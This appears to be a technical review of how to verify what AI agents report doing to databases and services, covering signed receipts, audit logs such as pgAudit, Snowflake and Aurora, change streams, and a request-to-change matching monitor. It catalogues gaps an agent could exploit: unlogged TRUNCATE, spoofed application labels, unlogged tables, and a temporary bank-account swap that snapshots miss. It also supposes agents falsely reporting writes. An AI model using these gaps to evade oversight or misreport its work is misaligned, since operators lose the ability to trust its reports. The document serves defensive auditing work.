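Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the signing key to the service that receives the agent's request, such as a payment provider or a hosted database. His protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. An issuer signs an access token for the agent. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the issuer's signature stops the agent from substituting another key.
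2. The agent sends the token with its request. The service checks the token, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the input and output, the time, and whether the request succeeded, failed or met a refusal.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public Merkle log with witnesses.
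5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks their signatures and their place in the log, and decrypts them.

Sello is designed to work even if an attacker controls both the agent and the company operating it. The design assumes that the attacker has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key, and that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. Anyone who steals a service's key can forge its receipts until the service revokes the key. The thief could also backdate those receipts, so the owner relies on when the log accepted each one, not the time written inside it.

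Figuera measured how fast the protocol runs, but not how often its receipts would expose a false report. On a laptop, creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. These times exclude network delays because he used a simulated log. An owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of computing time, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to using Sello. The obstacle is that no services had adopted it when Figuera described it in May 2026.

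The receipts would also give a database auditor limited evidence, because they contain digests and not the data itself. An owner who has the SQL from the agent's log can check that the service received exactly that statement. If the agent left a call out of its log, the receipt shows that a call took place but not which statement was sent. If one company runs both the agent and the database, it also controls the signing key, so the receipts are independent only of the agent.

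### When a service refuses to sign or colludes

Sello doesn't force services to issue receipts, and Figuera admits that they currently have no reason to. An owner who finds no receipt can't tell whether the agent did nothing, used a service that doesn't sign receipts, or acted somewhere outside the protocol.

Figuera suggests comparing receipts with the agent's own log. By his own analysis, a logged call may appear to have no receipt for an innocent reason, such as the owner searching the wrong log or the log's index not covering the field searched. He nonetheless writes that a missing receipt means either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. A log operator could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and those ten would pass every check. Owners can guard against this by downloading the whole log or having services submit each receipt to several logs, but neither method recovers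 a receipt that the service never created.

Figuera proposes that certain services send signed messages at regular intervals, whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would suggest somebody was suppressing records. He has not built this, and he notes that the agent's operator could block the messages too.

A colluding service can issue a validly signed receipt for a write it never made. Figuera proposes looking for receipts from other services involved in the same action. This could work for a purchase that involves a shop, a payment provider and a courier. An update to one row in one database usually involves no other service, so the owner would have to check the stored data instead.

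### Entries lost before anyone can seal them

Records can also disappear without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and appends every decision, execution and result to a log file. The log was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost entries without warning when several processes wrote to it at once.

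| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were torn, meaning only part of the text had survived. The program that read the log skipped such lines without reporting them, so nobody would have learned of them without a separate check.

A seal can't prevent this kind of loss, because it covers only what reached the file. Suppose two processes both read c21e as the latest digest and each writes a third entry. If one overwrites the other, the surviving entry links correctly to c21e, and the chain verifies even though an entry is missing. If both survive, one of them breaks the chain, and the checker reports an accidental collision as tampering. A signature added afterwards would be as valid on the damaged log as on a complete one.

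Jing fixed the problem by making each process lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the disk had stored it. No entries were lost in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid collisions by sending all events through a single writer, which also numbers them. If a system assigns the number before it tries to save the event, a lost entry leaves a visible gap in the sequence.

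An auditor can't conclude much about missing entries from a valid hash chain unless the system also handles simultaneous writes correctly. With eight agents sharing a log like Jing's original one, nearly a third of their actions could be missing from it even if the agents did nothing wrong.

### Self-recording and independent recording

NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system, packages the record of an agent's run, signs it, has an outside service time-stamp it and enters it in a Merkle log. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. It also recorded every expected model call and tool call, but over ten scenarios its records contained only about 65% of the evidence they should have, because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check would detect it.

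In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) pays more attention to who does the recording. The document proposes a standard log format for agents, with a hash chain and optional signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, lists it as an individual draft, meaning it is one author's proposal and not an IETF standard. The August 2026 revision expires in February 2027 unless the author updates it.

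In that revision, Sharif distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent writes its own log, from independent recording by a separate component such as a gateway. Agents at the two lowest of five trust levels may record themselves, but the log should be marked as self-recorded. At higher levels, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own key. The draft uses "should" rather than "must" for this, so a system at those levels could still record itself and follow the format.

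The revision also requires high-risk systems to log the authorisation before any action that changes outside data, and expects them to log the outcome afterwards. If an agent crashed halfway through updating invoice 4711, the authorisation entry would remain and an auditor would know to check the database. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is reasonable when the agent is the only suspect, but the company that runs the agent usually owns the gateway too, and may have such an incentive.

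## What database audit logs record and miss

A database server can log the statements it receives without any help from the agent, so its audit log is an obvious place to check a claimed read or write. The log's contents depend on how the server was configured beforehand, and several of the most useful settings are off by default. PostgreSQL's pgAudit extension illustrates most of the difficulties with relying on these logs, and cloud services handle some of them differently.

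### Choosing what to log

PostgreSQL can log the text of every statement by itself, but the documentation for pgAudit, an auditing extension, gives a deliberately obscure example of why auditors need more. A user runs a block of code that joins the strings "import" and "ant_table" and creates a table with the combined name. The ordinary log contains only the block, so a search for "important_table" finds nothing. pgAudit also logs the CREATE TABLE command that ran inside the block, with the table's full name. An agent that writes its own SQL could produce code like this without trying to hide anything.

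The extension has two modes. Session logging covers whole classes of statement. The READ class contains SELECT and any COPY that takes data out of a table. The WRITE class contains INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE and any COPY that puts data into a table. Other classes cover function calls, permissions and changes to the database's structure. This setting switches on reads and writes:

```
pgaudit.log = 'read, write'
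```

Object logging covers particular tables or columns. The administrator creates a role for auditing (in PostgreSQL, a role is an account or a group of permissions) and grants it permissions on the data to watch. pgAudit then logs any statement that needs those permissions, whichever user runs it. In the documentation's example, the audit role has permission to update the name and password columns of a table of accounts, so pgAudit logs an update to a password but not to a description.

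Object logging keeps the log small but misses some activity. It doesn't cover TRUNCATE, so an agent could empty a watched table without leaving an entry. It also doesn't cover new tables until somebody grants the audit role permissions on them. If an agent copied customer records into a new table, object logging wouldn't record its later queries on the copy.

Session logging can produce too much data. pgAudit's developers warn that a log of inserts into a large table can take up many times more space than the data itself, and that logs often share a disk with the operating system. pgAudit can lose entries when the disk is full, so logging everything may produce a less complete record than logging selectively.

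Administrators can apply pgAudit's settings to the whole server, one database or one role, but a role's members don't inherit its settings. If a company turns on logging for a group role called "agents" and adds each agent's account to it, the agents will get the group's permissions but not its logging, so pgAudit won't log their queries.

### Reading two log entries

By default, pgAudit doesn't record the values a program sends separately from a statement, the names of the tables a query uses, or the number of rows involved. The settings `pgaudit.log_parameter`, `pgaudit.log_relation` and `pgaudit.log_rows`, respectively, add them.

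Suppose an agent logs in as billing_agent, looks up invoice 4711 and marks it as paid. With all three settings on, the log would contain lines of this form:

```
2026-10-05 14:02:11.318 UTC billing_agent finance [48211]: LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,7,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.invoices,SELECT status FROM invoices WHERE id = $1,4711,1
2026-10-05 14:02:11.904 UTC billing_agent finance [48211]: LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,8,1,WRITE,UPDATE,TABLE,public.invoices,UPDATE invoices SET status = $1 WHERE id = $2,"paid,4711",1
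```

Everything before "LOG" comes from a prefix that the administrator configures in PostgreSQL. The rest comes from pgAudit.

| Field | SELECT entry | UPDATE entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11.318 | 14:02:11.904 | When the server wrote the message |
| User and database | billing_agent, finance | billing_agent, finance | The account that logged in, and the database it used |
| Process ID | 48211 | 48211 | The server process that handled the connection |
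| Audit type | SESSION | SESSION | Session logging, as opposed to object logging |
| Statement and substatement | 7, 1 | 8, 1 | The entry's place in the session, and its place within the statement |
| Class and command | READ, SELECT | WRITE, UPDATE | The kind of operation |
| Object type and name | TABLE, public.invoices | TABLE, public.invoices | The table involved |
| Statement text | SELECT status... | UPDATE invoices... | The SQL, with placeholders such as $1 |
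| Parameters | 4711 | paid, 4711 | The values for the placeholders |
| Rows | 1 | 1 | How many rows the statement returned or changed |

Without the parameters, the second line would show that billing_agent had changed the status of an invoice, but not which invoice or what the new status was. Many programs send values separately from the SQL statement to protect against malicious input. The row count distinguishes an UPDATE that worked from one that matched no invoices.

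If a statement uses several tables, `pgaudit.log_relation` produces an entry for each one under the same statement number. An auditor who counts entries would therefore overestimate the number of statements.

pgAudit's statement numbers don't reveal statements that its settings excluded. In the documentation's example of an unlogged insert, described earlier, pgAudit numbered the table's creation 1 and the read 2, leaving no gap for the insert. A gap would more likely mean that pgAudit produced an entry and the logging system then lost it.

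No field contains the data a query returned. The SELECT entry shows that the agent got one row, but not whether the invoice was pending or paid at the time. If an agent had asked for all customers in the north, the log might show that it received 312 rows without showing who those customers were. Running the same query again might not return the same data, because the table could have changed since.

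### Why the log and the data can disagree

pgAudit can lose the entries for committed changes because it relies on PostgreSQL's ordinary logging system. According to pgAudit's list of caveats, that system doesn't force each entry onto disk together with the transaction, and it doesn't tell the session when a write to the log fails. An agent could therefore receive confirmation of a committed change whose log entry never reached the disk.

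A checker needs the transaction log or the stored data to discover that a logged transaction was rolled back. PostgreSQL's statement log can help a little, because its "all" setting also records explicit ROLLBACK commands. But if the connection dropped before the commit, there would be no such command to record.

PostgreSQL's manual used to make its logging sound more reliable. Older copies of the *Error Reporting and Logging* page state that the logging collector, a background process that writes messages to files, "is designed to never lose messages." In *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement in the runtime config*, Bauman (July 2025) asked the developers to add a warning because many companies rely on these logs for security and compliance.

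The replies were sceptical at first. Bruce Momjian, a PostgreSQL developer, asked why Bauman thought statement logging was best-effort. David Johnston argued that whether a transaction commits doesn't matter, because a SELECT returns its results to the client even if the transaction later rolls back. A log that left out rolled-back statements would miss real reads. This was a good point, but it didn't settle whether the server could lose log entries.

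Bauman then traced the code and concluded that a failed write to the log doesn't cancel the transaction. Johnston agreed, and added that crashing the server over a missing log message would be too harsh. Just over a year later, *Clarify the logging collector's guarantees* (Bossart, 2026) announced a correction to the manual for version 14 onwards, with no change to the software. The collector doesn't force its file onto disk or retry failed writes, so messages can disappear after a crash, power failure or write error. Auditors who had trusted the old wording were relying on a guarantee that the software didn't provide.

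pgAudit also doesn't log statements that PostgreSQL rejects because an earlier statement in the same transaction failed. The ordinary log records them as errors. Suppose an agent misspells a column name in one query and then sends `DELETE FROM customers` in the same transaction. The server rejects the deletion, but a reviewer who searches only for lines marked AUDIT wouldn't see the attempt.

Because pgAudit can't reliably audit superusers, its developers suggest restricting access to those accounts and using the set_user extension when someone needs extra rights for a particular job. An agent that only corrects invoices shouldn't need a superuser's password.

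Log files can also expire before anyone reads them. PostgreSQL's manual explains how to keep one file for each day of the week and overwrite it a week later. With that configuration, an auditor who arrives ten days after an incident would find the relevant file overwritten.

### When several agents look like one user

Shared accounts cause the same attribution problem for web applications as they do for agents. A web developer wrote in *idea: custom log_line_prefix components besides application_name*, a thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, that his logs always showed the user name written into the application's code and the network address of his own server. Ten agents that reach a database through one tool server would be just as hard to tell apart in its logs.

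Connection pools make it even harder to tell which agent made a change. Opening a database connection takes time, so a pool keeps several open and lends them to whichever program needs one. Process 48211 in the example might run an update for one agent at 14:02:11 and a deletion for another a second later. Both entries would have the same user, address and process ID, with consecutive statement numbers, so a reader could easily conclude that one agent had done both.

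Staff can run into this problem without agents or misconduct. Rafaniello (2017) reported in a Red Hat bug report, *It is impossible to identify the source process/appliance for each connection*, that when several appliances shared a PostgreSQL database, nobody could trace a connection to the appliance and process that had opened it.

PostgreSQL has a connection label, application_name, that administrators can add to every log line. A harness could put the agent's name and session number there. However, *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of posts about PostgreSQL settings, notes that many production databases leave it empty or at a library's default value. Any account can also set the field to any value.

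Programs can also change the label during a session. EDB, a company that sells PostgreSQL software, gives the example of pgAdmin, an administration tool that updates the field as its user moves between screens. If agents share a connection pool, the program would have to update the label every time it lent out a connection, or one agent's work could appear under another's name. An agent that can run any SQL it chooses could also give itself a false label with `SET application_name = 'nightly-backup'`. pgAudit can log SET commands, but only if the administrator has enabled its MISC class. The label is therefore useful for sorting the work of well-behaved agents, but it is much weaker evidence against an agent that might have changed it.

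A stronger remedy is to give each agent its own database credential. The server checks the credential at login, so the user name in the log no longer depends on a label the client supplies. A separate service could also create a temporary account for each session and delete it afterwards, so that each entry for that account would be traceable to one run of one agent.

Giving each agent its own account takes more work and computing resources. A pooled connection belongs to the account that opened it, so agents with separate accounts can't simply share a pool. If a hundred agents work at the same time, the database needs at least a hundred connections, and PostgreSQL runs a separate server process for each. Somebody also has to create and remove the accounts, grant their permissions and protect their passwords. Because pgAudit's settings don't pass from a group to its members, the administrator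 must either configure logging for every new account or switch it on for the whole database.

A simpler arrangement is to log in with a shared account and use the SET ROLE command to switch to a different role for each agent. pgAudit can log the switches, but it keeps using the original account's settings. An auditor would have to work out which role was active for each statement, and an agent that could run SET ROLE itself might switch to another agent's role.

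Some companies map separate identities from outside the database, such as certificates or staff logins, to one database account. PostgreSQL can record the original identity when a connection opens, and an auditor can match it to later log entries by process ID and time. This doesn't work for a shared connection pool, because the pool logs in under its own identity.

Even when each agent has its own credentials, a login shows only that whoever logged in had those credentials. If two agents run on the same machine and can read the same password file, either could log in as the other.

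### How cloud services differ

Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, records the tables and columns that each statement used. It separates direct objects, which the query names, from base objects, which supply the data. Snowflake's *Access History* illustrates the difference with views, which are stored queries that users can treat as tables. One view draws on a base table, and a second view draws on the first. When somebody queries the second view, Snowflake lists that view as the direct object and the table as the base object. An auditor checking who read a salary table can therefore find queries that never named it.

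The record also includes columns that a query used only to filter rows and columns it requested with an asterisk. A pgAudit entry for `SELECT * FROM invoices` doesn't list the columns, so the auditor would have to know which ones the table had at the time.

Snowflake uses its plan for running a query to record which columns the query accessed, so the record may include data that never moved. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* gives the example of a statement that copies a column from rows meeting a condition. Snowflake lists the column as a source even if no row meets the condition. The entry is good evidence that the statement ran, but it doesn't prove that the statement copied any values.

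Some accesses never appear in this view. Failed queries go into a separate query history. Snowflake also omits calls to RESULT_SCAN, which retrieves an earlier query's results, so an agent could reread them without creating a new record. For a chain of three or more views, the record includes the first view and the base table but not the views in between.

Snowflake also leaves out short queries that work only on hybrid tables, which are designed for frequent small transactions. The `AGGREGATE_ACCESS_HISTORY` view covers them, but it groups repeated queries by minute, user and query pattern. An auditor might learn that `billing_agent` ran a certain kind of update 40 times between 14:02 and 14:03, but not whether any of them changed invoice 4711.

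The main view keeps records for a year, but they can take up to three hours to appear. A program that checks an agent's claim five minutes after the work would often find nothing, even if the claim was true. The program also has to search for the right ID. Snowflake's Python connector can send several statements as one request and return a single parent ID instead of each statement's own ID.

Amazon Aurora is a managed database service compatible with PostgreSQL and MySQL. Its database activity streams send a record of activity to Kinesis, a separate Amazon service. According to AWS's *Monitoring database activity streams*, each stream includes the full SQL text, the objects accessed, the number of rows each write affected and, on the PostgreSQL version, the parameter values. Kinesis keeps the data for only 24 hours, and Aurora deletes the stream if somebody switches it off, so a company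 using Aurora has to save the records elsewhere to keep them.

AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Aurora with Database Activity Streams* states that database administrators have no access to the collection, transmission, storage or processing of the streams. The streams are therefore more independent than a pgAudit log that an administrator can switch off. A company that uses them still has to keep its database administrators from controlling the cloud account, because with that control they could stop the stream.

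Aurora has two modes for recording events. In asynchronous mode, the session continues immediately while Aurora saves the event in the background. In synchronous mode, which is available only for the PostgreSQL version, the session waits until the event is in durable storage. If Aurora can't save the event, the session eventually continues anyway, and AWS sends a notice that records may be missing, then another when the stream has recovered.

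For files, Amazon's S3 storage service offers server access logs, with one record per request. Somebody has to switch them on for each bucket, or container of files. O'Reilly's *Server Access Logging (Beta)*, a guide from the feature's early days, warned that the logs were unsuitable for auditing. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* now says that records are rarely lost, but that the log is not "a complete accounting of all requests". Records may arrive late, twice or not at all. In the first hour after somebody enables logging, S3 may record only some requests. AWS also notes that its usage reports for billing may include requests missing from the log.

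AWS recommends CloudTrail, its general audit service, for recording actions on files. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists a five-minute delivery interval for these events, and customers can check whether CloudTrail's log files were changed later. However, AWS charges for recording these events, and CloudTrail omits requests with invalid credentials. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried a wrong password would need the server access logs, which include those requests but are less reliable.

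| Record | Default state | Granularity | Delay | Delivery guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pgAudit | Logs no class of statement | Each statement, or each table within it | Written as the statement runs | None; best-effort |
| Snowflake ACCESS_HISTORY | Built-in view | Each statement, with its tables and columns | Up to 3 hours | None stated; excludes some queries |
| Aurora activity stream, asynchronous | Off until somebody starts it | Each SQL command | Near real time | Records may be lost; AWS reports the affected period |
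| Aurora activity stream, synchronous | Off until somebody starts it | Each SQL command | Session waits until the record is saved | Saved before work continues, unless saving fails; AWS reports the affected period |
| S3 server access logs | Off until somebody enables them | Each request | Usually a few hours | None; best-effort |

### Whether to stop work when logging fails

When a database can't write its audit log, it can either pause work until logging recovers or continue without a record. With PostgreSQL's logging collector, the database continues if a write to the log file fails but waits if the collector is too slow.

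The waiting can affect everyone who uses the database. PostgreSQL's processes send log messages to the collector through a pipe, which holds 64 kB by default on Linux, according to *All Your GUCs in a Row*. Once the pipe is full, every process that tries to log something has to wait. If the collector stopped reading, about thirteen 5 kB queries would fill the pipe. In *postmaster deadlock while logging after syslogger exited*, a user reported that a database hung after its logging process exited. The pipe was full of very long SQL queries, which agents can also generate.

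Many administrators use syslog, the standard Unix logging service, which often drops messages when it falls behind. In *sysout error log being truncated*, a user described a program that ran up to 1,000 inserts at a time. All the inserts succeeded, but only some appeared in the log. Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that most versions of syslog drop messages under enough load, and advised using something else if losing messages was unacceptable.

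Syslog can still stall the database, though. End Point Dev's *Log Jam* (2013) explains that a full buffer on the local machine makes the sender wait, while messages sent over the network to an overloaded log server are lost. Administrators who switch to syslog to avoid delays may therefore still get them, and should test the setup under load.

Database users have argued for years about whether a database should keep running when its logging fails. In *What happens when syslog gets blocked?*, decibel described a damaged file system that stopped PostgreSQL from writing its log and eventually blocked database processes. He wanted the database to keep running. Bill Moran agreed in the same thread in 2009 that he would rather lose log messages than the database, but said priorities would be different where auditing was critical.

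The right choice depends on the system. A hospital may reasonably prefer a gap in its log to a database that nobody can use. For an agent that corrects invoices overnight, a short pause would do little harm, while an unrecorded change could be expensive to investigate. But Aurora activity streams cover a whole cluster of database servers, so a company that chooses synchronous mode because of its agents also slows down everyone else who uses the cluster. Administrators can measure the delay, because AWS's *IPC:DamRecordTxAck* describes a wait event that appears while sessions wait for their activity to be recorded.

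Synchronous mode lets a company keep working even if logging fails completely, but Aurora's notices make the resulting gap much easier to handle. If AWS reports a possible loss between 14:02 and 14:09, an auditor can look for other evidence of what happened in those seven minutes. When syslog drops messages without notice, the auditor doesn't know which period to check, and any missing entry could have been dropped.

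A company could also respond to the first notice by locking its agents' accounts until the stream recovers, while its staff keep working. This works only if the agents don't share accounts with people or other essential programs. Some agent activity might still go unrecorded before the lock took effect, and an interrupted agent might later repeat a write that had already succeeded. Somebody would have to check the data for unfinished work before unlocking the accounts.

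## Confirming writes from stored data, and why reads are harder to confirm

An audit log may not show whether an update lasted, so an auditor has to check the stored data. This works for writes because they change that data. Confirming a read takes other evidence because reads leave the data unchanged, and what counts as having read a row isn't always obvious.

### How the transaction log records a write

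PostgreSQL calls its transaction log the write-ahead log, or WAL. When an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, the server does the following:

1. It loads the page that holds the invoice into memory, unless it is already there. A page is a fixed-size block of storage, normally 8 kB.
2. It adds a new version of the row with the status *paid*, and adds a description of this change to the WAL.
3. When the transaction commits, it adds a commit record and forces the WAL onto disk up to that point.
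4. It tells the client that the commit succeeded.
5. Some time later, it writes the changed page to the table's own file.

If the server crashes between steps 4 and 5, the table's file may still show the invoice as pending. When the server restarts, it replays the WAL and restores the change. If the server crashes before the commit record reaches the disk, it ignores the update.

This order makes the transaction log better evidence of a lasting write than the audit log, which can lose the entry for a confirmed commit. But administrators can switch off the wait in step 3 to make commits faster. A crash could then erase a write just after the agent received confirmation of it, and the agent's report would be wrong even though the agent made no mistake.

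### Turning the log into a list of changes

The WAL is hard to read directly because it describes changes to pages. Change data capture turns a database's log into a stream of row changes that other programs can use. PostgreSQL does this with logical decoding, which *Logical Decoding Concepts* defines as extracting "all persistent changes to a database's tables" into a format that readers can interpret without knowing the database's internals.

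An administrator first creates a replication slot, which works like a bookmark in the WAL. Starting from the bookmark, the decoder reads the records in order, looks up the names of the tables and columns, and groups the changes by transaction. By default it holds back each transaction's changes until it reaches the commit. It then passes them to an output plugin, which formats them. With the example plugin that comes with PostgreSQL, the invoice update would look like this:

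```
BEGIN 90211
table public.invoices: UPDATE: id[integer]:4711 status[text]:'paid'
COMMIT 90211
```

The number identifies the transaction. If the agent had rolled back its update, the stream would contain nothing about the invoice.

The slot has to exist before the agent starts work, because it doesn't cover earlier transactions. The server keeps its WAL files until the program reading the slot confirms that it has received the changes. If that program stops and nobody notices, the files can fill the disk.

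### What the change stream leaves out

A WAL record normally contains the transaction's number but not the account that ran it, so the three lines above don't show whether an agent or an accountant paid the invoice. A company could add a column for the account name and have a trigger fill it in, which would put the name into the stream. This still wouldn't distinguish between agents that share an account.

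The stream omits unlogged tables, which PostgreSQL keeps out of the WAL to save time and empties after a crash. If an agent with permission to create tables copied customer records into an unlogged table, the copy wouldn't appear in the stream. Changes to a table's structure don't appear as row changes either, so if an agent removed a million invoices with DROP TABLE, the stream would show no row deletions.

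A setting called replica identity determines which old values PostgreSQL records. *Logical Decoding* explains this setting in the manual for QHB, a database that shares much of PostgreSQL's documentation. By default, PostgreSQL records only the old row's primary key, which identifies the row. The line above therefore shows that the invoice is now paid but not that it was pending before. If the invoice were deleted, the stream would include its number, 4711, but none of its contents. Administrators can have PostgreSQL record the whole old row, but this makes the log larger.

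An administrator can also interfere with the log. In *Carving database storage to detect and trace security breaches*, Wagner, Rasin and colleagues (2017) point out that administrators of Oracle, MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQL Server can switch to a new log file, run a statement, switch files again and delete the file that recorded the statement. Some databases also let administrators turn off the log for certain operations, such as bulk loading. Copying the stream to another machine as changes happen reduces the risk, because deleting a log file doesn't delete the copy.

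### Comparing snapshots

An auditor without a change stream can compare copies of the data from before and after the agent's work. The previous night's backup may serve as the first copy. This method also covers unlogged tables and structural changes if the copies include them.

A snapshot comparison shows only the net difference, so it misses any change that somebody reversed in between. Suppose that an invoice includes the supplier's bank account, and an agent changes it for a few minutes:

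| Time | Event | Bank account on invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | First snapshot | A |
| 14:02 | Agent changes the account | B |
| 14:05 | Payment program reads the invoice and pays it | B |
| 14:10 | Agent restores the old account | A |
| 15:00 | Second snapshot | A |

The two snapshots match, so comparing them would support a report that the agent never changed the bank details, even though the money went to account B. The change stream would contain both updates, each with its new value and its position in the commit order.

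Taking snapshots every five minutes would probably have caught this change, but it could still miss an update that an agent reverses within a second. Snapshots also combine the changes made by everyone who used the database in the interval. If an agent and two employees edited invoices between 14:00 and 15:00, comparing the snapshots from those times shows the net change but not who made each edit.

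### Matching requests to changes

Someone with a list of committed changes still needs to decide whether each one belongs to a request. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) presents a procedure for this, developed while studying SAGA, a system that controls which AI agents may contact each other. SAGA depends on a central service, the Provider, which registers users and their agents and enforces each user's rules about contact. A controller handles the requests and a database stores the registrations.

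The researchers assumed that an attacker might have taken over part of the Provider, and designed a monitor to catch it. The suspect is therefore the service and not an agent, but the same comparison could expose a harness that reports writes it never made. The monitor gives every request an identifier that also accompanies the resulting database change. It then works through the two logs together:

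1. For each request that reported success, it scans forward in the database's log for a change with the same identifier.
2. It flags any change it passes on the way as unjustified, because no request accounts for it.
3. If it finds no match within a set time, it flags the request as suppressed. The client received a success message, but the database stored nothing.
4. If it finds a match, it compares the contents. A new registration must equal what the client sent, and an update must change exactly what the client asked to change.
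5. It checks whether the rules in force at that moment allowed the request, using its own reconstruction of the database. It checks refusals in the same way.
6. It applies the change to its reconstruction and moves on to the next request.

If the monitor can also see the traffic between the controller and the database, it can work out which of them was at fault. Applied to an agent that corrects invoices, the first four steps could produce results like these:

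| Request that reported success | Committed change with the same identifier | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Set invoice 4711 to paid | Invoice 4711 set to paid | Match |
| Set invoice 4712 to paid | None | Suppressed request |
| Set invoice 4713 to paid | Invoice 4731 set to paid | Contents differ |
| None | Supplier record deleted | Unjustified change |

The third case matches one of the attacks Laws and colleagues carried out, in which a compromised database applied a rule change to the wrong agent and reported success. An auditor who only counted requests and changes would have found one of each and seen no discrepancy.

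The time limit in step 3 has to allow for honest delays. The researchers model the delay between the two logs with a log-normal distribution, a common choice for response times. If F(W) is the share of entries that arrive within time W, and ε is the share of false alarms the operator will accept, the limit is:

```
W = F⁻¹(1 − ε)
```

They chose 100 milliseconds for a controller on the US east coast and a database on the west coast, expecting this to eliminate nearly all false alarms.

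They tested the monitor with a controller that altered or suppressed messages at random. Over 60 seconds, the monitor detected every attack after a short delay. A Provider with monitoring handled about 95% as many of the most common requests as one without. The figure was about 1% for a version that replicates the whole Provider so that it keeps working correctly even if some machines are compromised.

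Laws and colleagues also tried a method for users who have no access to either log. An auditor makes requests whose correct outcome is already known, such as revoking an agent and then trying to contact it. If attacks affect a share α of requests, each check catches an attack with probability q, and the auditor makes m checks in every cycle of length δ, the expected time to the first detection is:

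```
δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)
```

The test used 15-second cycles, attacks on 30% of requests and three checks, each certain to detect an attack if one occurred on the request it tested. With these values, the formula gives an expected detection time of about 23 seconds. This method catches a service that misbehaves often, but it can't confirm a particular write made by someone else. It also fails if the service can recognise the auditor and behave properly during the test.

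The monitor's perfect score depends on strong assumptions. Laws and colleagues assume that it has a complete record of requests and responses and a true view of the database. They recommend reading the database's files directly, in case an attacker controls the software that answers queries. But in the experiment they read the database through ordinary queries, and only the controller was malicious, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would catch a database that gives false answers.

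Matching would also be harder for an agent that writes its own SQL. Each SAGA request should produce one predictable change, while a single UPDATE can affect 500 invoices and set off triggers that alter other tables. The stray notification row in the EffectMatch example would count as unjustified even if the company wanted it. An auditor would need a rule to work out which changes each statement should cause. The procedure also assumes that changes commit in the order of the requests, but in a database with many connections, a short request can commit before a long one that started earlier. The monitor would therefore have to look for a matching request in both directions before raising an alarm.

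Ordinary database changes don't carry a request identifier, so the tool that sends the SQL would have to add one, for instance in an extra column. If the agent connected to the database directly, its changes would lack a valid identifier and would correctly show up as unjustified.

The procedure can't detect a leak. In one of the attacks on SAGA, the controller copied a user's email address and password to a file as the user registered. The registration itself was correct, so its request and its database change would match.

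### Where evidence of a read can come from

Davis (2007) wrote on a PostgreSQL mailing list (*Re: audit sql queries*) that auditing SELECTs was the trickiest part of the job and that triggers could handle everything else. A read leaves the data unchanged, so an auditor has to rely on the text of the query, a copy of the reply, or the pages left in the server's memory.

*Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) gives two reasons against the seemingly most direct solution, keeping a copy of every reply. Copying replies slows down the database, especially when queries return a lot of data, and a reply may not show which data the query disclosed. For example, a query for the addresses of all diabetes patients returns only addresses, but anyone who knows the query also learns who has diabetes.

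Rerunning a logged query works only if the auditor can restore the data as it stood when the query first ran, and even then the results may differ. For example, a query for any ten customers, with no order specified, may return a different ten.

### Which rows a query has read

"The agent read this row" can mean that the server scanned the row, that the reply contained it, or that it influenced the answer. These can be different sets of rows. Suppose a table holds three salaries, in thousands, of 50, 60 and 90, and an agent runs:

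```sql
SELECT MAX(salary) FROM employees;
```

Without an index on salaries, the server scans all three rows. It returns the number 90 and no employee's row. To find the rows that influenced the answer, the auditor can remove each row in turn and run the query again. If Q is the query, D the data and t a row, then t mattered when:

```
Q(D) ≠ Q(D without t)
```

| Row removed | Maximum of the rest | Did the row matter? |
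|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | No |
| 60 | 90 | No |
| 90 | 60 | Yes |

This test counts only the highest salary as read. That is a sensible answer to which row produced the 90, but the agent also learned that neither of the other two employees earns more than 90. The test also handles ties poorly. If two people earned 90, removing either of them would leave the maximum unchanged, so neither row would count as read, even though the agent learned the top salary.

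### Counting every row behind a total

Agrawal and colleagues at IBM wanted companies to be able to tell a patient which people had seen her medical data. Their system logs the text of every query along with its time, user and purpose. Triggers copy each change to the data into separate backlog tables, so an auditor can reconstruct any table as it stood when a query ran.

The auditor describes the sensitive data, such as the diseases of everyone in one postal area, in a language close to SQL. The system first discards queries that can't be relevant, such as those that ran outside the period being audited or didn't use the disease column. It runs the rest against the reconstructed tables. A query is suspicious if at least one row is "indispensable" both to it and to the auditor's description, meaning that removing the row would change the result of each. The query for diabetes patients' addresses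 would be suspicious if one of those patients lived in the area, even though its result mentions no disease.

For totals, averages and maximums, they apply the test to a version of the query without the calculation. `SELECT MAX(salary)` becomes `SELECT salary`, which returns a list of three numbers. Removing any row shortens the list, so all three salaries count as read. They justify this with the example of an employee who earns exactly the average for her department. Leaving her out wouldn't change the average, but she may have refused to let the company use her salary in such calculations, and an audit should show that the company used it.

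In tests on IBM's DB2 database, read queries required no extra work beyond logging their text. The backlog tables made updates much slower. Changing a single row took about three times as long with a simple index on the backlog, and updating a whole table took about ten times as long. The hardware dates from around 2000, so those ratios may differ on a modern server.

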